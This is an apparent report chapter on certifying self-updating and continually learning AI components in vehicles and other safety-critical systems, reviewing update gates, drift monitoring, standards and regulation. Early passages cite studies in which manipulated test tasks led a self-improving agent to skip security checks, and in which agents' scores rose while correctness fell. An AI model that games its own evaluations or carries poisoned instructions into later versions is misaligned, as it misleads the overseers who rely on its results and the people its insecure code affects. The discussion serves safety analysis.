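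Most measurements so far come from software agents and small learning tasks rather than vehicles, and they are not very encouraging. In one study that Pu and colleagues describe, the scores used to decide whether to accept an update rose while correctness by an external standard fell. *SGM* (2025) tests a statistical gate meant to accept a change only if it can certify an improvement. On an image-recognition task, one change improved accuracy by an average of 2.35 percentage points over 25 paired runs, but the gate could not certify it because a lower confidence bound for the gain was about minus 80 points. A gate that cautious would reject many good updates, and a supplier under pressure might be tempted to relax it.

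Rolling back to an earlier version may also fail to remove a fault permanently. Pu and colleagues report an experiment in which manipulated test tasks led a self-improving agent to add an instruction to skip a security check on websites. Its successors inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for harmless tasks, even after evolving further on clean tests. A car maker that went back to version 7 but trained version 9 on data from version 8's journeys could reintroduce version 8's faults in the same way. To prevent this, it would have to record which version each piece of data came from and remove the suspect data. According to Pu and colleagues, there is still little evidence that such repairs last across later versions.

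### When a learned model no longer fits

Old evidence can also lose its value without any update to the system, for instance if a city repaints its lane markings. Research on lifelong self-adaptation addresses this by adding a second loop above the adaptation controller. This loop monitors the system's learned models, detects when they no longer fit, and updates them.

*Self-evolving Embodied AI* (Feng, Wang and Zhu, 2026) lists signs that a robot or vehicle needs a new model. These include a persistent decline in performance, growing uncertainty, good evaluation results that systematically don't match what happens in the real world, and new observations that contradict the predictions of its model of its surroundings. In the car, the second loop could compare predicted with measured stopping distances. A difference that grew only on wet roads might point to a new road surface, while one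 that grew on all roads would suggest worn brakes or tyres.

A change in how often a rare event happens takes a long time to detect from one car's data. If late braking increases from 1% to 2% of journeys, the expected number in 1,000 journeys rises from 10 to 20. An alarm set at 17 late-braking journeys would detect the increase nearly four times in five and would go off by mistake less than 3% of the time. The fleet makes 1,000 journeys in about a quarter of an hour, but one car making two journeys a day needs 500 days. If every car learns online and develops its own faults, the fleet's data cannot replace data from that car.

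An alarm also shows only that the current model has become worse. It provides no evidence that a retrained one will be safe, so until somebody has checked the new model, the car should drive more slowly or under a narrower range of conditions. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that no system yet combines all the forms of self-evolution they describe, and they say that models which redesign themselves lack sufficient guarantees of stability and safety.

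### Small changes that add up

The gradual loss of safety margin described earlier can get past every test if engineers compare each version only with its predecessor and the test is too coarse to detect a small deterioration. Suppose version 7 brakes late 100 times in 10,000 journeys, and the rule rejects a new version only if it brakes late at least 24 more times than its predecessor over the same number of journeys, since smaller differences could easily be due to chance. A version that is 5% worse than its predecessor would pass about nine times in ten. After twelve such updates, late braking would be 80% more frequent.

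Comparing every version with version 7 as well would probably stop this by the fifth update. An absolute limit would also help, provided the test is large enough to detect a violation. But the supplier must not be free to change the measure. Pu and colleagues point out that when a system revises its own evaluation criteria, a higher score may reflect the new criteria rather than an improvement.

Drift can also occur when different suppliers change different parts. Suppose the car in the earlier braking example has sensors that detect an obstacle at 60 metres. It needs 50 metres to stop from 20 m/s, with a delay of 0.5 seconds and a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared. One update reduces the detection distance to 55 metres, another increases the delay to 0.6 seconds, and new brake pads reduce the deceleration to 4.6. Each change is safe on its own, so it passes if its supplier tests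 it in an otherwise unchanged car. Together, the changes leave 55 metres of warning for a stop that takes about 55.5 metres, and only a test of the complete car in its current state would reveal the problem.

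## What do laws and standards allow?

Version 8 needs permission to drive, even if the argument for it is sound. The rules differ on who grants that permission and whether it can also cover later versions. They differ most on online learning, because the car then changes the component itself and nobody releases a file for an authority to examine first.

The rules also differ in how binding they are. A regulation binds everyone it covers, while a standard binds a company only if a law or contract refers to it. Even so, a company that ignores an established standard will find it hard to defend itself after an accident. Guidance describes what a regulator expects to accept, but applicants may propose something else.

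### Rules that discourage learning in service

The general standard IEC 61508 contains the best-known objection to machines that change themselves. It sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels, from SIL 1 (the least demanding) to SIL 4, and rates techniques for each level. One of its software tables covers fault correction by AI and "dynamic reconfiguration", in which a system rearranges itself after a fault. *AI at work* (2021) notes that the entry for AI is neutral at SIL 1. *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) describes dynamic reconfiguration as undesired from SIL 2 to SIL 4 and points out that functional safety standards require a predictable system.

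A developer can still use a technique marked "not recommended", but has to justify it during safety planning and get the assessor to agree. The entry on AI covers only AI that corrects faults, so it does not cover AI that drives a car. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) interprets the table more broadly, treating the training of a neural network as dynamic reconfiguration, and concludes that current standards forbid or strongly discourage it. This seems to stretch the table, because training that ends before release does not reconfigure the running system.

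The entry fits an adaptation controller much better. The underwater vehicle described earlier, which replaces a slow sensor with a faster one, does what the table discourages, even though software checks every configuration beforehand. Another part of the same standard describes AI as a very efficient way to predict and correct faults, so an assessor could find support in the standard for either view.

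These entries date from 2010, when Edition 2, still the current edition, was published. National committees of the IEC had until 16 May 2025 to vote on a draft of the new software part. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for Edition 3. The draft scope in BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* uses three classes of AI technology, defined in a 2024 technical report. Developers can handle class I with existing safety standards. Class II needs additional measures, which the draft leaves to a separate specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. For class III, nobody has yet identified sufficient measures, and the draft applies safety integrity levels only to the hardware that runs the AI. A speed controller that no longer learns might reach class II, but one that keeps learning would probably fall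 into class III, because nobody can yet demonstrate the properties of its future versions.

Some researchers doubt that any table of techniques can do this job. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) argues that simple rules for deriving safety measures from an integrity level do not suit machine learning. It proposes that developers choose measures for each system and justify them in an assurance case. Adler and Kläs (2022), writing for KAN, a German commission on workplace safety and standardisation, add that regulators should concentrate on the top-level claims, since a detailed requirement may be irrelevant to a valid argument for a particular machine. This would give developers of self-adaptive systems more freedom, but a regulator who sets only the top-level claim has to judge every argument individually, which takes much more expertise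 than checking a table.

In *Rethinking Certification for Higher Trust and Ethical Safeguarding of Autonomous Systems*, Kusnirakova and Buhnova identified 27 relevant documents for road vehicles, issued or reconfirmed between 2016 and 2022, and evaluated 14. Seven had measures for updating a certified system without repeating the whole certification. One of these, UL 4600, calls for records of the change, thorough testing and monitoring on the road. Others gave no information about updates, so a car maker could not tell whether its certificate would still be valid after the car was updated to recognise a new traffic sign.

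Their 2023 review covers updates, not whether a car may learn by itself. It predates ISO/PAS 8800, a specification on AI safety in road vehicles. According to Kusnirakova and Buhnova, a standard typically takes three years from proposal to publication, during which a supplier that updates monthly would release 36 versions.

Aviation authorities distinguish most clearly between frozen and learning models. FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* calls a frozen model "learned AI" and one that adapts in its operating environment "learning AI", and calls for different assurance methods for each. Urban Air Mobility News quotes the agency as saying that a manufacturer can assure learned AI as part of design and validation. ACAS X, the newer aircraft collision avoidance system, is an example of machine learning in the design process. Learning AI, by contrast, may adapt in ways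 that degrade its performance and weaken its original safety profile, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*.

The roadmap does not forbid learning AI, but its chapter on applying the principles to aircraft certification covers only learned AI. A manufacturer seeking approval for a learning flight controller would therefore have to develop a method with the agency, without a precedent.

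The European authority, EASA, takes a similar position. Its March 2024 guidance covers machine learning that assists people or cooperates with them, and assumes that developers train the model beforehand and freeze it. A proposed third issue, on which EASA (2026) accepted comments until 12 August, adds advanced automation and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. A developer can complete the trial and error in a simulator and freeze the result, so including reinforcement learning does not amount to permission to learn in flight.

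### Changes approved in advance

Medical devices have the most developed system for approving future changes. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) traditionally assesses a device at a single point in time and expects it to stay largely the same, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains. Changes often need a new submission, so a manufacturer who wanted to retrain a model every few months could spend most of the year waiting for decisions.

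A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) avoids this. The manufacturer submits the plan together with the device, and once the agency has authorised both, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without asking again. The current guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), dates from August 2025. Like the version of December 2024, it asks for three documents:

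- Description of modifications: the specific changes that the manufacturer plans to make.
- Modification protocol: how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce each change. It covers data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures.
- Impact assessment: the benefits and risks of the changes, and how the manufacturer will reduce the risks.

The manufacturer must also show which part of the protocol applies to each change. This prevents a common evasion, in which a plan lists ambitious changes and describes careful tests that do not measure what those changes affect.

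The update of Fibresolve shows how such a plan works. Fibresolve is a locked system that helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a lung disease. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the updated version had to meet the statistical targets for sensitivity and specificity set for the original. The developers put each patient's data in only one set, so that the model would not be tested on patients it had been trained on. They also checked that the new version was not inferior to the previous one in subgroups of patients. The fixed targets protect against the gradual drift described in the previous section, and the subgroup comparison could reveal harm that would not show up in an average.

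*Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* stresses that a plan permits neither general autonomous learning nor unrestricted replacement of the model. *AEGIS* reports that, in practice, manufacturers still lock their devices after authorisation. The FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with machine learning by June 2026, so a shortage of such devices does not explain the lack of devices that learn after authorisation.

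Few manufacturers use even the permission available to them. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) describes a study by Patryk Dabek and colleagues of 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43, or 5.4%, had a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). Of these plans, 72% reported a list of modifications, a protocol, an impact assessment and a way of notifying users. The most common way to notify users was to change the label or instructions, which a busy doctor may easily miss.

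Dabek and colleagues see a missed opportunity and suspect unidentified barriers, but it may also be that some manufacturers have no changes planned. The study covers medical software of all kinds, and its summary does not break down the 43 devices by type. The FDA's hypothetical examples include software for patient monitoring, skin lesions and ventilator settings. The ventilator example is closest to the speed controller, because a wrong setting can injure someone before a person has time to check it.

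The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, follows the same idea for high-risk systems. If a provider makes a "substantial modification", the system needs a new conformity assessment, which checks whether it meets the Act's requirements. A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance or changes the system's purpose. The Act expressly allows systems to continue learning in service, and the resulting changes do not count as substantial if the provider predetermined and documented them at the first assessment.

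Article 15 also requires developers to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which a learning system's biased outputs shape its later inputs, and to address any loops that remain. Suppose a car that keeps learning passes cyclists too closely on one road. Some cyclists start to avoid that road, so the car meets fewer of them there and learns to drive faster.

*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* finds that the Act does not specify how narrowly a provider must define its predetermined changes. "The model will improve with experience" is clearly too vague, but it is unclear whether a range for overall accuracy would be enough. More fundamentally, *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* notes that developers of innovative systems often cannot anticipate the changes they will need. The proposed reform would bring change control plans into EU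 medical device law, but it would not solve this problem.

Providers have more time to answer these questions than the Act originally gave them. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). It postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

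The Act leaves cars and aircraft to their own approval laws, but it obliges the European Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws. This has begun in aviation, where EASA proposed detailed specifications for AI trustworthiness in November 2025 in response to the Act.

### Rules written for machines that change

The EU Machinery Regulation (Regulation (EU) 2023/1230) applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. It would cover a warehouse robot but not ordinary road vehicles. If a machine performs a safety function using machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour", a term used in the regulation, the manufacturer must involve a notified body in certifying that function. A notified body is an independent organisation designated by a member state for such assessments.

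The manufacturer must also consider hazards that could arise as the machine evolves in the ways intended. The control system must keep the robot within its defined task and movement space, and it must always be possible to correct the robot. Most importantly, the manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions during the risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operator may then change settings or rules in a way that could create a danger, even while the machine is learning.

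The robot may learn quicker routes between the shelves as long as it cannot also learn to approach people more closely than the safety limit allows. If it learns where people usually walk and uses this to decide when to slow down, the learned part performs a safety function and the notified body has to assess it. This division is sensible because it puts the strictest demands on the learning that could hurt somebody. However, the regulation does not define "self-evolving", and it is debatable whether the term covers a network that the manufacturer trained once and froze.

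For road vehicles, the most relevant rules come from the UN Economic Commission for Europe, whose Regulation No. 156, in force since January 2021, covers software updates. The car maker needs a certificate, valid for at most three years, for its update management system. Before each update, the car maker has to determine whether the update affects any system that the type-approval authority has approved. If so, the authority may have to extend the approval or grant a new one before the cars receive the update.

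The car must reject updates that somebody has tampered with. For over-the-air updates, the car maker must inform the user, make sure the battery has enough power, and ensure that the car returns to its previous version or a safe state if installation fails. This last duty is narrower than the rollback discussed in the previous section, because it doesn't cover a version that installs correctly but then takes wet bends too fast.

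UN Regulation No. 157 sets requirements for automated lane keeping, including a safety management system that continues after the car is on the road. In January 2026, the UN's working party on automated vehicles approved a draft of a broader regulation on automated driving systems, which would also require a safety case and monitoring in service. These rules do not apply in the United States, where car makers certify their own vehicles and the regulator intervenes afterwards, mainly through investigations and recalls.

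| Rules | New frozen version | Learning in service | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508, Edition 2 | Possible after impact analysis and new verification | Reconfiguration and AI fault correction discouraged from SIL 2 | The safety assessor |
| FAA roadmap | Assurance before release | Needs methods of its own | The FAA |
| FDA change control plan | Possible within the plan | Only as far as the plan covers it | The FDA, in advance |
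| EU AI Act | Possible if planned, otherwise after a new assessment if substantial | Possible if the provider predetermines the changes | The provider or a notified body, depending on the system |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Possible, with new duties after a substantial modification | Possible within fixed safety limits | A notified body, for learned safety functions |
| UN Regulation No. 156 | Possible, with a new or extended approval where needed | No clear procedure | The type-approval authority |

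### Version 8 under two sets of rules

If version 8 is a frozen file, the UN update rules would require the car maker to tell the authority about it and submit evidence, because speed control is part of the car's approved driving system. Once the authority agrees, the car maker records the new version and releases it to the fleet. The adaptation controller may still refuse version 8, for instance because this car has the older brakes, but it cannot accept a version that the authority has not approved.

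The authority provides the independent reader that automatic assurance cases lack, but its review takes time. If each decision takes six weeks and a new version arrives every four, the car maker must either have several applications open at once or skip some versions. Skipping versions does little harm if they only make the ride smoother. But if version 7 needs an urgent correction, the car maker may have to lower the fleet's top speed until the authority decides.

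Online learning fits these rules badly. Regulation No. 156 defines an update as a package that brings software to a new version, and a car that adjusts its own weights receives no package. The car maker must keep a register of the approved software, with data for checking that nobody has altered it. After one day of learning, 50,000 cars could have 50,000 different sets of weights. None would match the register, and the check would not show whether an attacker or the learning process had changed them.

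The car maker could ask the authority to approve the learning process and its limits as part of the vehicle type. The regulation doesn't plainly rule this out, but it also doesn't explain how the authority should assess it. It would be simpler to collect data from the fleet, retrain the model centrally and release the result as version 9. The fleet would still learn from experience, and the authority could examine what it had learned.

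If future EU vehicle rules adopted the AI Act's approach to planned changes, the car maker could document monthly retraining in advance, together with the tests each version must pass, the limits it must stay within and the conditions in which it may drive. Version 8 would need no new assessment if it followed that plan. If it detected cyclists later than the plan allowed, the change would no longer count as planned, however much its average accuracy had improved.

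For online learning, the same approach is more permissive than the UN rules but harder to satisfy. The car maker can state in advance that no learned change may raise the commanded speed above the stopping limit, because a separate program can enforce this. But it can't predict how late each car will brake for cyclists after a year of learning, so it would have to define an acceptable range and show that every car stays within it. The law would allow such learning, but the car maker could hardly supply the evidence, because detecting that a rare event has become twice as common may take more than a year with data from a single car, as the previous section explained.

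### Should certification itself become dynamic?

Kusnirakova and Buhnova think certificates should change along with the systems they describe. They propose checking a certificate's validity continuously and linking the certificate to the vehicle's reputation. The certificate could take values on a scale instead of being simply valid or invalid, and it would be valid only in certain contexts. It would also cover ethics, using "ethical digital identities", a concept from Cioroaica, Buhnova and colleagues.

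They are right that a car can have a valid certificate and still be unsafe, because a faulty update has escaped the checks or its owner has not installed an urgent security fix. Other cars that check only the certificate would trust that car too much. Continuous checks could quickly detect an outdated software version, and this requires only a reliable list of current versions, not a new theory of trust.

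Reputation is a weaker basis for suspending a certificate, although Kusnirakova and Buhnova suggest that a serious drop in it could do so. Reputation depends on reports, which have the same weaknesses as the trust scores discussed earlier. They can be false, and good reports from dry motorways reveal little about icy roads. They are a good reason for the authority to investigate, but they should not decide the outcome unless the first consequence is mild, such as a lower speed limit.

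A scale still requires a yes-or-no decision. Kusnirakova and Buhnova mention that it could measure the number of updates or the time since the last official check. As with a trust score, somebody has to set a threshold, which then serves the same purpose as the old certificate. The scale may be useful for deciding which cars to inspect first.

Making validity depend on context is the most convincing proposal. In the example given, two cars might safely exchange weather data even though neither should trust the other enough to drive close behind it. Conditional safety certificates and the operating conditions of an ordinary safety case already work in much this way.

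Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues (2022) develop this point in *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems*, proposing that authorities approve a system for particular uses in particular contexts and revise those approvals as they learn more. Modelling and testing continue throughout the system's life, and each informs the other. An authority might first allow version 8 on dry motorways in daylight, add rain after six months, and remove tunnels if the data show a problem there. Like a staged release, this limits the harm from a mistake and produces evidence that tests before deployment cannot provide.

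The opposing case is for a fixed version approved by someone outside the company. One careful review then covers the whole fleet, and investigators can run the same version again after a crash. The FAA also wants a clearly identified designer to remain responsible for the system, and responsibility is much harder to establish if a certificate has changed several times during a journey because of reports from anonymous cars.

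But even a version that is never updated can perform worse as its surroundings change, and *AEGIS* warns that the FDA's database of adverse events cannot capture gradual deterioration. If every correction requires a full new assessment, manufacturers also have a reason to leave a mediocre model alone. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* reports that the cost of reassessment often leads medical device manufacturers in Europe to sell static models.

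These positions are less opposed than they appear, because Bakirtzis and colleagues' proposal does not require the component to change. An authority can approve a fixed version 8 and still revise the contexts in which it may drive. The car could leave a context automatically when its monitors find a problem, but only the authority could add a new context. This keeps most of the benefits of dynamic certification but gives up rapid adaptation to situations that nobody anticipated. That is a real loss, though there is so far little evidence that such adaptation would be safe in a component that can kill people.

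### Does any law require trust?

These regimes require manufacturers to control risks, document what they have done, inform users and give people a workable way to intervene. None of them requires anyone to trust a system. One aim of the AI Act is to promote trustworthy AI, but its requirements for high-risk systems cover areas such as risk management, data, records, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. The FDA requires reasonable assurance that a device is safe and effective.

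Where the rules do mention trust, they often treat it as a hazard. The AI Act requires developers to help human overseers remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. In a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) warns that operators may trust an AI system too much or too little, and that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. Both texts in effect call for calibrated trust, but neither sets a number that a test could check.

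Trust between machines receives even less attention. Kusnirakova and Buhnova reviewed 14 vehicle standards and found that none includes any form of trust management for cooperating vehicles, which they consider one of the most urgent gaps. Ethics appears only a little more often. One series of reports deals with human factors and societal trust, while four other documents mention ethics mainly through the term "unreasonable risk", which ISO 21448 defines by what society finds morally acceptable. That definition lets an assessor reject an obviously dangerous car, but it helps little in judging an update that makes passengers safer and cyclists less safe.
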